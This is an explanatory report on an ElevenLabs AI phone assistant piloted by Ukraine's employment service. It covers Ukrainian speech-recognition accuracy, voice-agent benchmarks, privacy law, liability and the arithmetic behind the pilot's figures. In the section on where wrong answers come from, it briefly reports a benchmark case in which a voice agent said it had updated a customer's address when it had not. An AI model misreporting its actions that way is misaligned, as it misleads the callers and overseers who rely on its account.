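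Compression removes more detail, and a weak mobile signal can drop short stretches of speech. Someone who calls during an air raid alert may be in a noisy, crowded shelter, so the calls that only the assistant can take may also be among the hardest to understand.

Figures for Russian, a related language, suggest how much this matters. *T-one*'s developers compared their recogniser, built for phone calls, with Whisper large-v3, OpenAI's widely used open model. Whisper got 5.78% of the words wrong on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, but 19.39% on call-centre recordings. The phone line explains only part of that difference, because people also speak less clearly on calls than when reading aloud. T-one, which is about a twentieth of Whisper's size, got 8.63% wrong on the same calls. A buyer should therefore ask any supplier for results on phone calls.

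### How to measure recognition errors

Word error rate, the usual measure, compares the software's transcript with one made by a person. It adds up the wrong words (*S*), the missing words (*D*) and the extra words (*I*), and divides the sum by the number of words actually spoken (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose the recogniser misses one of the ten words in Olha's question, "не" ("not"), and writes «Я перебуваю на обліку. Чи можу я отримати ваучер?» The word error rate is 10%, but the transcript now means "I'm registered. Can I get a voucher?", and the correct answer to that question is no. The language model could apply the rules correctly and still tell somebody who qualifies that she can't get a voucher.

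If the recogniser had instead written "отримать", a colloquial form of "отримати", the word error rate would also be 10%, but the answer wouldn't change. *WELER* (2026) criticises word error rate for giving every change the same weight and ignoring meaning, and proposes a different measure. A service should therefore also count errors in the words that decide an answer, especially negations, numbers, dates and terms such as "облік".

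### How well software recognises Ukrainian

Several groups tested speech recognition in Ukrainian in 2025 and 2026, though most of them used speech that is much easier to recognise than a phone call. The most common test set is FLEURS, in which native speakers read translated Wikipedia sentences aloud. ElevenLabs used it to compare its Scribe v1 recogniser with competitors. *Best model by language*, a ranking from the dictation app Handy, used it for 16 open models. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, combined FLEURS with Common Voice and trained separate versions of Whisper for 102 languages.

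Soniox (2025), a competitor of ElevenLabs, tested on YouTube videos instead, with 45 to 70 minutes of audio per language. The hardest test, in *Building ASR Resources for the Hutsul Dialect of Ukrainian* (Kyslyi, Orlovskyi and colleagues, 2026), used a reading of a novel written in the dialect of the Hutsuls, a people of the Carpathian mountains.

| Test | Speech | System | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
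| ElevenLabs | Read sentences | Scribe v1 | 3.5% of words |
| ElevenLabs | Read sentences | Whisper large-v3 | 9.5% of words |
| Handy | Read sentences | Parakeet-ultra (best of 16) | 5.71% of words |
| Handy | Read sentences | Whisper large-v3 | 6.28% of words |
| Singh and colleagues | Read sentences | Whisper large-v3 | 3.21% of characters |
| Singh and colleagues | Read sentences | Best version trained for Ukrainian | 2.57% of characters |
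| Soniox | YouTube videos | Soniox | 8.5% of words |
| Soniox | YouTube videos | Scribe v1 | 13.5% of words |
| Soniox | YouTube videos | Whisper large-v3 | 14.0% of words |
| Kyslyi and colleagues | Novel in Hutsul dialect | Whisper large-v3 | 60.79% of words |
| Kyslyi and colleagues | Novel in Hutsul dialect | Whisper large-v3, trained on the dialect | 14.32% of words |

The figures from Singh and colleagues count characters, so they look lower than the others. A single wrong letter makes a whole word wrong.

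ElevenLabs and Soniox each had a commercial interest, and each came out ahead in its own test. Whisper's error rate on FLEURS is 9.5% in ElevenLabs' comparison but 6.28% in Handy's, perhaps because they cleaned up the transcripts differently before counting errors. A gap of one or two percentage points between two suppliers is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate, unless the same people tested both in the same way.

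The difference between kinds of speech is much larger. Scribe v1 made almost four times as many errors on the YouTube videos as on the read sentences. A Polish test found a similar gap using speech closer to a phone enquiry. In *Quality of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Pietroń, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026) measured a word error rate for Scribe of 3.29% on Common Voice and 10.58% on about nine hours of real conversations between doctors and patients. Whisper's error rate rose from 6.3% to 42.26%. The two systems were only three points apart on Common Voice, the easier test, so a buyer who looked only at that result would have missed how badly Whisper handled real conversations.

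ElevenLabs has since released Scribe v2. Its version for recorded files made the fewest errors in a benchmark of English speech, getting 2.3% of words wrong, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. A phone assistant, however, has to recognise speech as it arrives. Vals AI gives the live version, Scribe v2 Realtime, a word accuracy of 94.9%, or an error rate of 5.1%, on a different set of recordings. None of the Ukrainian tests includes either version.

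#### Accents, Russian and surzhyk

The Hutsul figures are an extreme case. One man read the whole novel, which has many dialect words and old expressions, and a Hutsul calling a government office would probably speak closer to standard Ukrainian. Training on the dialect helped a great deal, but partly because the software had learned that one reader's voice. Orlovskyi, Guzii and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling ASR for Hutsul Dialect*, later collected about 60 hours of speech from 40 people. Their trained model got 3.24% of characters wrong for speakers like those in its training data and between 5.33% and 17.24% for others. An average over all callers would hide the high error rates for some speakers.

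Some callers speak Russian. In Soniox's test, Scribe v1 had a lower error rate in Russian (8.3%) than in Ukrainian, though each language was tested on different videos. That result is only useful if the assistant detects the language, because a recogniser set to Ukrainian may transcribe Russian speech as Ukrainian words. The partners haven't said how the assistant handles these callers.

Many others mix the two languages in surzhyk. *Towards an automatic recognition of mixed languages* (2019) describes it as Ukrainian grammar with Russian elements and reports the most speakers in the east, south and centre of the country. Olha might say "на учоті", from the Russian for "on the register", instead of "на обліку". A language model would probably interpret the phrase correctly if the recogniser transcribed it accurately. But the approved texts use "облік", and a recogniser built for standard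 Ukrainian could replace "учоті" with something else.

Surzhyk, a mix of Ukrainian and Russian, can also cause trouble after speech recognition. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) tested language models on dishes from the region and found that Qwen and Llama, two families of open models, did worse in Ukrainian on dishes that people often called by a Russian name. The test used text and pictures, so it doesn't give an error rate for speech.

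The conditions that matter most for this phone line remain untested. None of the Ukrainian figures comes from phone calls or live recognition, and none covers surzhyk, callers who switch languages partway through, or background noise in a shelter. The employment service could test these conditions by having people transcribe a few hundred of its calls and comparing the results by region and way of speaking.

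### What benchmarks of voice agents add

A voice agent can transcribe a caller perfectly and still give a wrong answer, so researchers also test whole agents. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight. A language model played the customer, speaking with a synthetic voice over simulated phone audio. A task counted as completed only if the agent left the right entries in the company's database and gave the customer the required information.

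With clear American speech and no interruptions, the voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks. With noise, various accents, dropped audio and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85%. GPT-4.1, which also works in text but doesn't reason before it replies, completed 54%, barely more than the best voice agent in good conditions. Much of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5 therefore seems to come from having to answer at once rather than from the audio.

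Accents lowered the completion rate most in the retail tasks, by an average of 10 percentage points. The drop was 18 points for xAI's agent but only one point for Google's. The agents also made different turn-taking mistakes. OpenAI's responded to nearly everything, including coughs and remarks to other people in the room. xAI's was better at ignoring these but interrupted the customer in 84% of turns.

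These scores don't transfer directly to Ukraine. The test was in English and didn't include the chain of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis. The agents often failed because they got a customer's name or email address wrong, even when the customer spelled it out. The Ukrainian assistant doesn't need these details because it can't open files, and the questions it gets are mostly easier.

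The models have also changed since the test, which used versions from late 2025 and early 2026. *DuplexWorld* (2026) argues that voice agents are now far more capable and need harder tests. It scores 3,825 conversations from 156 written scenarios, with five sets about businesses and one about navigation. It also cites an earlier benchmark, EVA-Bench, in which no system was good at both getting the task right and holding a pleasant conversation. A buyer should ask for both scores, since an agent that sounds natural may be less accurate.

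### Where wrong answers come from

Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed conversations. On tasks that most agents completed with clean audio but not in realistic conditions, reasoning errors and transcription errors each caused a third of the failures, so better speech recognition would remove only some of the mistakes. In one conversation, the agent said it had updated the customer's address when it had not.

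On the Ukrainian line, an error at any step could give Olha a wrong answer. The recogniser might miss "не" ("not"), or the assistant might reply to only half of her question. Some recognisers also transcribe words nobody said. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (Wright, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) examined this fault in Whisper. If it happened while Olha was looking for a document, the assistant could start answering a question she hadn't asked.

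The search can fail even if the transcript is right. Webex's *Building AI Agents that get knowledge retrieval right, every time* explains that it may miss a passage or return one that is only loosely related. If the knowledge base still contains the January voucher guide, that guide matches Olha's question just as well as the October resolution does. The software also splits long documents into passages. One passage might hold the rule that excludes people who have recently trained at the insurance fund's expense, and the next the exemption for displaced people. If the search returned only the first, the assistant would turn away somebody who qualifies.

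The language model can then misuse the right passage. It might drop a condition to keep the reply short, or fill a gap with something plausible from its training, such as a rule that applied two years ago. Finally, the voice might misread a number. (The caller can mishear one too, so it helps to repeat sums and dates.)

A knowledge base makes some of these mistakes less likely because the model doesn't have to rely on memory, and staff can change a rule without retraining the model. It doesn't help when the system mishears a question, and the answers can only be as good as the texts in it. The most useful habits are deleting the old rule on the day the new one takes effect, keeping each exception in the same passage as its rule, and instructing the model to say so when the texts don't contain an answer.

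Models also make mistakes in Ukrainian itself. Galeshchuk, Maksymiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Gold-Standard Benchmark for Evaluating Ukrainian Language Proficiency in LLMs*, tested them on grammar and spelling, and the best model got only 59.6% of the questions right. This score makes the models look worse than they are because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) notes, a single question in that test can require up to a dozen separate judgements. Language errors, such as phrases copied from Russian, are awkward for a state service but seldom make an answer factually wrong.

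The assistant can confirm a detail before it answers: "You're not registered as unemployed, is that right?" This takes a few seconds and would catch the missing "не" ("not"). Checking every question would be tiresome, so it makes sense only where a yes or no reverses the answer.

Recognition mistakes are also the easiest to overlook afterwards. ElevenLabs' platform can grade finished calls automatically by giving the transcript to a language model. If the transcript wrongly contains "I'm registered", "No, you can't get a voucher" looks like a correct answer. A reviewer can find the error only by listening to a recording of the call. ElevenLabs reports a factual error rate below 2% for the pilot, but it hasn't said whether the checks used the audio or only the transcripts.

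## Protecting callers' data and rights

Reviewers need recordings to find the assistant's recognition errors, but recordings can leak, and callers often say more than their question requires. The assistant can't open case files, so everything personal in a call comes from the phone connection or from the callers themselves:

- their voice and, usually, their phone number
- the job they lost and who employed them
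- the town they fled and where they live now
- a disability or illness that limits the work they can do
- their military status, for example when a veteran asks about retraining

Some of this private information could put people in danger during a war. Russian intelligence could use a list of veterans, or of people who left occupied towns and may still have relatives there. Fraudsters could target people who are waiting for a payment. Deleting names doesn't always protect callers, because someone who says she was the only pharmacist in her village can be identified without her name.

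The assistant needs very little personal data to answer general questions. It needs the age of Olha, the invented 48-year-old bookkeeper, but not her name. It should therefore never ask for names or document numbers, and should discourage callers from offering them. ElevenLabs' *Privacy* describes one setting that stops the platform from saving audio and another that removes sensitive details from conversations. The company hasn't said whether the employment service uses either setting, or how well the second works in Ukrainian.

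### Where a call's data can go

ElevenLabs' *ElevenAgents Terms* (2026) allow ElevenLabs, its affiliates and service providers, the phone provider, and the company behind the language model to process what callers say. If the assistant transfers the call, a summary of the call also goes to the contact centre. The employment service is responsible for deleting any copy held there.

ElevenLabs sets out its standard rules in *Retention*, *Data residency*, the *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) and the *Data Processing Addendum* (2026):

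| Question | Standard rule |
|---|---|
| How long does ElevenLabs keep audio and transcripts? | Two years, unless the customer chooses another period |
| Where does it store them? | In the United States, or in the EU or India for enterprise customers that arrange it |
| Can it use them to improve its products? | Yes, until the customer opts out |
| What happens when the contract ends? | It deletes an enterprise customer's content within 30 days, apart from backups and anything the law requires it to keep |

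Neither ElevenLabs nor the ministry has said which of these rules apply to the Ukrainian line, whether the line records calls, or which company's language model processes them. Neither has mentioned a privacy notice for callers.

The ministry probably has its own contract with ElevenLabs. The company's *Pilot Terms* (2025) rule out public-facing use and set a normal length of 30 days, so an 80-day pilot with real callers can't have run on them unchanged. Its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) also requires government bodies to get the company's written approval, which covers only the uses it specifies. A negotiated contract may well protect callers better than the public terms do. The ministry could settle most of the open questions by publishing the contract's clauses on data.

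Under the ordinary terms, customers give ElevenLabs a permanent licence to use their content to improve its services, and opting out later doesn't undo what the company has already done with it. The *Pilot Terms* rule out such training. A public body should therefore have the same promise in writing before the first call. ElevenLabs' *Zero Retention Mode (Enterprise)* says the company's agreements with outside language model suppliers prohibit them from training on customers' content.

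Even when calls are stored in the EU, support staff, the safety team and subcontractors may process them from other countries. To keep the processing in the EU as well, a customer has to connect through the programming interface and switch on Zero Retention Mode. ElevenLabs then stores no recordings of the agent's calls and no transcripts that contain personal details, according to its *Zero Retention Mode (per-agent)*. The customer can get information about a call only through a webhook, an automatic message that the platform sends to the customer's system after the call.

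This arrangement could suit an employment service because ElevenLabs would keep almost nothing, and the service could hold the records it needs on its own servers. But ElevenLabs would find it harder to investigate faults. The service would also have to secure the records itself, and moving them from a well-protected commercial server to a badly protected government one would not make them safer.

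### What SOC 2 and GDPR compliance cover

ElevenLabs says its platform meets public-sector standards "including SOC 2 Type 2 and GDPR". SOC 2 Type 2 is an auditor's report and GDPR is a law, so they support different conclusions.

In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines a company's controls, such as who can reach customer data and how staff respond to a break-in. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months, so it is stronger. Companies choose which categories the auditor examines. ElevenLabs lists security, availability and confidentiality, but not the other two, privacy and processing integrity (roughly, whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

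The audit is therefore decent evidence that ElevenLabs runs its platform with care. It doesn't cover how the Ukrainian service set up its assistant, how long the service keeps calls or whether the answers are right. A certified platform can still be set up to keep calls for the wrong length of time or to answer from outdated information.

A buyer should also make sure it can see the report. ElevenLabs' *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) promised a SOC 2 Type II report to customers who made a reasonable request and kept the report confidential. The April 2026 version offers a report, which "may include" SOC 2, only to customers whose contract entitles them to one. In both versions, the customer accepts the report in place of its own audit unless the law requires more.

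The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, divides duties between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. ElevenLabs' addendum makes the company a processor and leaves the customer to inform callers and obtain any consent the law requires. Elsewhere, the company says more cautiously that its platform is "designed to align with applicable GDPR requirements". Whether a particular phone line complies depends on what the controller does as well as on the product.

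The standard addendum lists sensitive data as "N/A" and sets no special safeguards. This is a poor fit for an employment service's phone line, because callers will mention disabilities and illnesses even if no one asks. The ministry's contract should therefore cover health information.

### What Ukrainian law requires of the line

#### Personal data

The main statute is still the Law on Personal Data Protection of 2010. Parliament amended it substantially in 2012 and 2013, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Ukraine*. Ukraine is also bound by the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention and its 2001 protocol, according to Linklaters.

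The 2010 law requires the service to have a legal basis for using callers' data. The service's statutory duties are a better basis than consent, because someone who rings at night has nobody else to talk to and can't freely refuse. When a body collects people's data, Article 12 entitles them to know who controls it, what it includes, why the body is collecting it, who else will receive it and what rights they have. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published such a notice for its digital education platform. The employment service could publish one for the phone line and mention it in the greeting.

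The law is stricter about health data, and two of its other rules complicate the use of a foreign supplier. Article 4 has traditionally allowed only public enterprises managed by a state body to process data for it. Neither partner has explained how a private company could comply with this rule, and anyone copying the project should ask a lawyer. Article 29 treats countries in the European Economic Area and parties to the 1981 convention as safe destinations for data. The United States is neither, so storing data there, as ElevenLabs does by default, needs a further justification.

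Callers can also ask for the data the service holds about them. Since the assistant doesn't ask for names, staff would have to check that the phone number belongs to the person asking, then find the call by number and time.

Enforcement is weak. The parliamentary human rights commissioner supervises data protection and can carry out inspections, but the commissioner's own representative for information rights, Yulia Derkachenko, called this role "not a natural one". ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026), which quotes her, reports that the office received 2,254 privacy complaints last year. The government planned to have an independent commission working by the end of 2026. ZMINA's *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026) reports that there was still no such regulator in late October.

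A replacement for the 2010 law, bill 8153, has been in parliament since 2022. In June 2026 it had passed its first reading and was awaiting its second, according to SUD.UA's *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* (2026). The bill would give bodies 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator, require public authorities to appoint data protection officers and protect people from automated decisions. The protection from automated decisions would affect this assistant little while it only gives information. The 72-hour limit would matter more, because ElevenLabs promises only to tell customers about a confirmed breach "without undue delay". A contract signed now could set a limit in hours for that notice.

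#### Complaints and requests by phone

Ukraine's 1996 Law on Citizens' Appeals covers proposals, requests and complaints to public bodies. People can make them orally through official contact centres and hotlines, and an official has to register them. The body must normally reply within a month, or within 15 days if the matter needs no further study.

Unlike Olha's question about vouchers, a complaint needs more than an answer. If a caller tells the assistant, "I want to complain about the Poltava office", somebody has to take the caller's name and address, because complaints can't legally be anonymous, and an official has to register the complaint. During working hours, the assistant can transfer the call. At night, it could take the details for an operator to register in the morning, or explain how to complain in writing. Taking the details is easier for the caller, but it is an exception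 to the rule that the assistant shouldn't ask for names. Neither partner has said what the assistant does with complaints.

#### Language

The 2019 law on the state language makes Ukrainian the working language of public bodies and the default language of customer service. The assistant therefore has to greet callers and answer in Ukrainian. But the law on appeals allows callers to use Ukrainian or another language acceptable to both sides.

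These rules don't require the assistant to converse in Russian, but it should still try to understand callers who speak Russian or surzhyk, and transfer them to an operator if it can't. A displaced person from Donetsk shouldn't miss information about benefits because the software was built for standard Ukrainian.

### Whether callers must know that the voice is an AI

Ukraine has no general law on AI, and its 2010 data law doesn't expressly require a public body to tell callers that a voice is synthetic. The clearest duty comes from the terms of the supplier, ElevenLabs. Before a conversation starts, its customers must tell each person that they are dealing with an AI, that ElevenLabs and its service providers process the conversation, and whether the system records it. These terms date from October 2026, so they don't show what callers heard in the spring, and the ministry hasn't published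 the greeting.

European rules point the same way but bind Ukraine less firmly:

| Rule | What it requires | Position in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe's AI convention, Article 15 | States should seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know they are dealing with an AI | Ukraine signed it in 2025, but has to ratify it before it can be binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | In force in the EU since 2 August 2026; Ukraine is aligning with it as a candidate country |

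The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року*, its AI strategy to 2030, lists the convention among the international frameworks it has adopted, but that entry doesn't mention ratification. The strategy plans full alignment with the AI Act between 2027 and 2030. Until then, Ukraine is relying on a voluntary code for companies, official recommendations and a scheme for testing new products. It has yet to choose a regulator for the AI market. (The published text of the strategy still has blanks where the approval date and number should be.)

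The date in the table applies to the duty to inform people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving some existing systems more time, but under Article 50 this covered only a separate duty to mark synthetic content in a form that machines can detect. The AI Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people inside it use their system's output. A lawyer could argue that this includes answers to Ukrainian refugees who call from Warsaw, though nobody seems likely to enforce the Act against this line.

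The exception for obvious cases wouldn't help much here. The ministry chose a supplier known for natural voices, and the more natural the voice, the less obvious it is that the speaker is an AI. Diia.AI users have to switch on voice mode in the settings first, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Just say your request*, but someone who dials the employment service hasn't chosen to talk to an AI and may expect an operator.

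A short greeting can easily tell callers that they are talking to an AI and how their call is handled. ElevenLabs' *Disclosure requirements* offers a sample that starts "Hi, I'm an AI assistant" and ends with a web link, which is of little use on a phone call. A better greeting might be: "Hello, I'm an AI assistant, not a person. ElevenLabs and its AI suppliers process this call, and we record it. Please don't give your name or any document numbers." This takes about twelve seconds in English. Playing a fixed recording is safer than letting the language model choose the wording.

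The supplier's sample text for websites goes further and asks users to agree to the training of machine learning models. A state employment service shouldn't copy that sentence, because people who need to ask about their benefits aren't in a good position to bargain over it.

### Who answers for wrong advice

Iryna, another invented caller, is registered as unemployed and has to hand in a missing document. She rings one evening to ask how long she has. The correct answer is ten days, but the assistant tells her thirty. She brings the document on day twenty and loses a month's benefit. (The deadlines are invented too.)

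Iryna has no contract with ElevenLabs and can't sue software, so her claim would be against the state. Article 56 of Ukraine's constitution gives people a right to compensation for harm from the unlawful decisions, actions or inaction of public bodies, and under Article 1173 of the Civil Code the state must pay whether or not the body was at fault. Iryna would still have to show that the wrong answer was unlawful and that it caused her loss. The service might argue that a phone line gives only general information, or that she had the correct deadline in a letter. It is uncertain how a Ukrainian court would decide.

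Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on its website had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

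The ruling has no force in Ukraine, and it concerned a customer and a company rather than a citizen and the state. But its reasoning fits Iryna's case well, because she rang the official number and had no way of knowing that this answer was less reliable than any other.

Whether the state could then recover the money from ElevenLabs depends on their contract. The public terms would make that hard, because the customer is responsible for every conversation and must cover claims against ElevenLabs that arise from the customer's agent. Customers are also supposed to review the AI's output before using it, which nobody can do during a live call. The service can only check the approved texts and test the assistant beforehand.

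The same terms state that the platform can't reach emergency numbers and make the customer responsible for telling people how else to get help. This matters because the line stays open during air raids. If an injured person calls, the assistant should immediately tell them to hang up and dial 112.

#### Getting the benefit back

Compensation would be slow, so Iryna should first ask the employment centre to accept the late document on the grounds that its own phone line gave her the wrong deadline. Whether it can depends on the rule that set the deadline. If it refuses, she can complain to a higher office or go to an administrative court, normally within six months of learning about the decision. The ombudsman can help if the service mishandled her data, but a wrong deadline isn't a data protection matter.

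At each step, somebody will ask what the assistant told Iryna. Moffatt had a screenshot, but Iryna has only a call log on her phone with a number, a time and a duration. If ElevenLabs stores nothing and the service hasn't kept its own copy, neither she nor the service can show what the assistant said. A transcript would usually be enough, unless the speech recogniser had misheard her question.

Deleting recordings quickly protects callers' privacy, but callers may need the recordings to seek a remedy. Iryna has six months to go to court from when she learns that she has lost the benefit, which may be a month or two after the call. Keeping recordings for about nine months would cover most such cases, and staff could keep the recording of a disputed call until the dispute ends. ElevenLabs keeps recordings for two years by default, which seems longer than a line for general questions needs.

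The service could also give callers their own record. After an answer about a deadline or a sum of money, the assistant could offer to text them the rule, a link to the official page and a reference number for the call. A text that used the approved wording instead of the model's would have shown Iryna "ten days" that same evening.

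## Checking what the pilot's figures show

All the published results come from the partners that ran the pilot, ElevenLabs and Ukraine's Ministry of Economy and Environment. They gave totals and averages but didn't explain how they measured any of them.

| Measure | Ministry | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the assistant took | Nearly 2,700 | 2,698 in 80 days |
| Share of all calls to the line | Not given | About 25% |
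| Average time to answer | 18 seconds | 18 seconds, down from 30 to 40 |
| Factual error rate | Not given | Below 2% |
| Routine enquiries | The assistant processes around 20% of those in working hours | The assistant resolves about 20% end to end |
| Calls outside working hours | The assistant took all of them | More than 20% of all calls, none of them answered before |
| Calls to the whole line | About 4,000 a month | Not given |

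The partners' figures overlap enough for some arithmetic to test them.

### How many calls the line received

If 2,698 calls were a quarter of the total, the whole line received about 10,800 calls in 80 days. That is about 135 a day, or 4,050 in a 30-day month, which is close to the ministry's figure of 4,000. "About 25%" could mean anything from 22.5% to 27.5%, which would give between 3,700 and 4,500 calls a month.

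The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both partners probably took their numbers from the same call log. They also counted calls rather than people, so Andrii, the invented caller whose benefit was late, would count twice if he reached the assistant at 9 p.m. and an operator the next morning. An assistant that answers calls without resolving the caller's problem can therefore increase the number of calls it is meant to handle.

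### When the assistant took its calls

More than 20% of all calls, or at least 2,160, came outside working hours, and the assistant took them all. It took 2,698 calls in total, so at most 540 of them came during working hours, including those during air raid alerts. The line received about 8,630 calls during working hours, so the assistant took no more than 6% of those.

Rounding changes this result, but not by enough to matter. If the assistant took a share *a* of all calls and a share *h* of all calls came outside working hours, its share of the remaining calls is (*a* − *h*) / (1 − *h*):

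| Assistant's share of all calls | 20% of calls outside working hours | 22% outside | 24% outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 3% | Under 1% | Not possible |
| 25% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 27.5% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

To answer 20% of the calls made in working hours, the assistant would have had to answer 36% of all calls to the line, or nearly 3,900. ElevenLabs doesn't date its figure of "more than 20%" for calls outside working hours, so it may come from before the pilot. Even if that share had fallen to 15% by the pilot, the assistant could have answered at most 12% of the daytime calls.

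At least four-fifths of the assistant's calls came when no operator was at work, so the pilot was mainly a night and weekend service. The daytime calls came to nine or ten per weekday. At three minutes each, they would have saved the whole contact centre about half an hour of talking a day.

That does little to support the deputy minister's claim that the assistant lets operators focus on more complex cases. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that Alibaba's customer service staff gave more attention to the chats they handled themselves once an AI took over some of the others. But those workers were handling several chats at once, while a phone operator already deals with one caller at a time.

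The same ceiling also limits how much time alerts can have taken up, because the assistant takes every call during them. If people ring at a steady rate, alerts filled at most 6% of working time, or about half an hour of an eight-hour day. Anyone who knows where the operators work could compare this with the public record of alerts for that region. If alerts there averaged an hour per working day, either people rang much less during them or one of the published figures is wrong.

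### What "20% of routine enquiries" could mean

The partners give the same number but describe it differently. ElevenLabs counts questions that the assistant resolved. The ministry counts questions that the assistant processed in working hours, and the Ukrainian wording in Finance.ua's report means that the assistant took them on, not necessarily that it resolved them.

If the 20% is the share of routine daytime enquiries that went to the assistant, its 540 daytime calls would be a fifth of 2,700 routine enquiries. Those enquiries would make up 31% of all daytime calls, which is plausible for an employment service, where many callers want to know about their own cases. The routine share would be lower if some of the 540 calls came during alerts. On this reading, the assistant may have answered nearly every routine question it received.

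The pilot went much worse if the assistant resolved only 20% of routine questions. Even if all 2,698 calls were routine, it would have resolved about 540 of them. Operators could have handled some of the others, but most of the calls came when no operator was available to take a transfer.

The 20% figure could also be a recent level instead of an average. The ministry says the assistant "already" processes around 20%, which suggests that its daytime share grew during the pilot. If it took no daytime calls for the first 55 days and a fifth of them for the last 25, its average daytime share would be about 6%. The 20% could then still refer to all daytime calls.

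A mix-up is also possible, because 540 is also 20% of the assistant's own 2,698 calls. Someone summarising the results could have changed "20% of its calls were in working hours" to "20% of calls in working hours".

The figure seems most likely to mean the share of routine daytime enquiries, because the ministry's English and Ukrainian wording both support that reading and it is consistent with the arithmetic. The partners could resolve this by publishing how many routine questions the assistant received and how many of those callers did not need help from anyone else.

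### Whether the wait fell to 18 seconds

Suppose the assistant picks up in 2 seconds and takes a quarter of the calls, while operators still need 35 seconds to answer the rest. The average for the whole line is then

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 35 ≈ 27 seconds

To bring it down to 18, the operators would have to answer in about 23 seconds, a third faster than before.

The average time to answer fell from 35 to 27 seconds, but most of that drop would not have helped daytime callers. Night calls used to go unanswered, so the average left them out. They are now included at 2 seconds each. Night callers have clearly gained, but a fair test of waiting times would compare only working hours, before and during the pilot.

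The assistant took few of the operators' calls, so whether they could have become a third faster depends on which calls it took. A standard queueing model, which assumes that calls arrive at random and vary in length, gives a rough idea. The line's daytime calls average about 19 an hour over a week of five eight-hour days. With two operators and an average call of 160 seconds, both guesses chosen to reproduce the old wait, the model gives an average wait of 35 seconds.

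If the assistant takes 6% of these calls at random, the average wait for an operator falls only to 30 seconds, and the average for the whole line falls to 23. If it takes the same number of calls, but only when both operators are busy, the average wait for an operator falls to 19 seconds and the line's average to about 15. So the reported 18 seconds is possible if the assistant mainly takes calls that arrive when both operators are busy.

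Air-raid alerts could also explain the shorter average wait. If one daytime caller in 200 used to wait half an hour for the operators to return from a shelter, those calls would have added nine seconds to the old average. With the assistant answering them, the average would drop sharply even though most callers noticed no difference. The contact centre may also have hired staff or had a quieter spring, and ElevenLabs doesn't say which months the 30 to 40 seconds cover.

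Finally, the 18 seconds may be the average time that callers to the assistant wait for the first useful reply, including the greeting. ElevenLabs calls the figure the average time "to an answer", and the ministry calls it the average response time. Either phrase could have that meaning. If so, the figure would not measure anything about the operators, and comparing it with the earlier 30 to 40 seconds would be a mistake.

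An average also leaves out anyone who gave up before the call was answered. The share of callers who waited more than a minute and the share who hung up while waiting would be more useful, and most contact centre software records both.

### How much an error rate below 2% proves

If the 2% error rate is a share of calls, about 54 of the 2,698 calls contained an error. But ElevenLabs hasn't said whether it counted calls, answers or statements. If each statement had a 2% chance of being wrong and a typical call contained five statements, nearly 10% of calls, or about 260, would contain at least one error.

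The error rate also depends on which calls are counted. A call can hardly contain a factual error if the assistant transfers it straight away or the caller hangs up during the greeting. If only 540 calls included a substantive answer and 54 of those answers were wrong, the error rate would be 10% among those calls but still 2% among all calls.

Then there is the size of the sample. Suppose reviewers checked 200 calls and found 3 errors. They could truthfully report a rate of 1.5%, but another 200 calls might have contained one error or six. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate this uncertainty. For an observed rate *p* in *n* calls, its two limits are

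(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 3 errors in 200 calls, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 4.3%. Across the whole pilot, that means between 14 and 117 calls.

| Calls checked | Errors found | Observed rate | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
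| 800 | 8 | 1% | 0.5% to 2.0% |
| 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.6% |

A supplier could write "below 2%" for all four results, but for the two with an observed rate of 1.5%, there is a good chance that the true rate is above 2%. The ranges also assume a random sample of calls. If staff checked the calls that were easiest to judge, a larger sample wouldn't correct the bias.

If ElevenLabs used a language model to grade the transcripts, the model's own mistakes matter because the errors it has to detect are rare. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's grading of voice-agent calls with a conventional program's. The two agreed on 99.1% of individual checks but disagreed on 3 of 88 whole calls (3.4%), which is more than the error rate ElevenLabs reports. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, including those of a second language model, the program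 was right about as often as the models. To measure an error rate as low as the one ElevenLabs reports, people have to check at least some of the grades.

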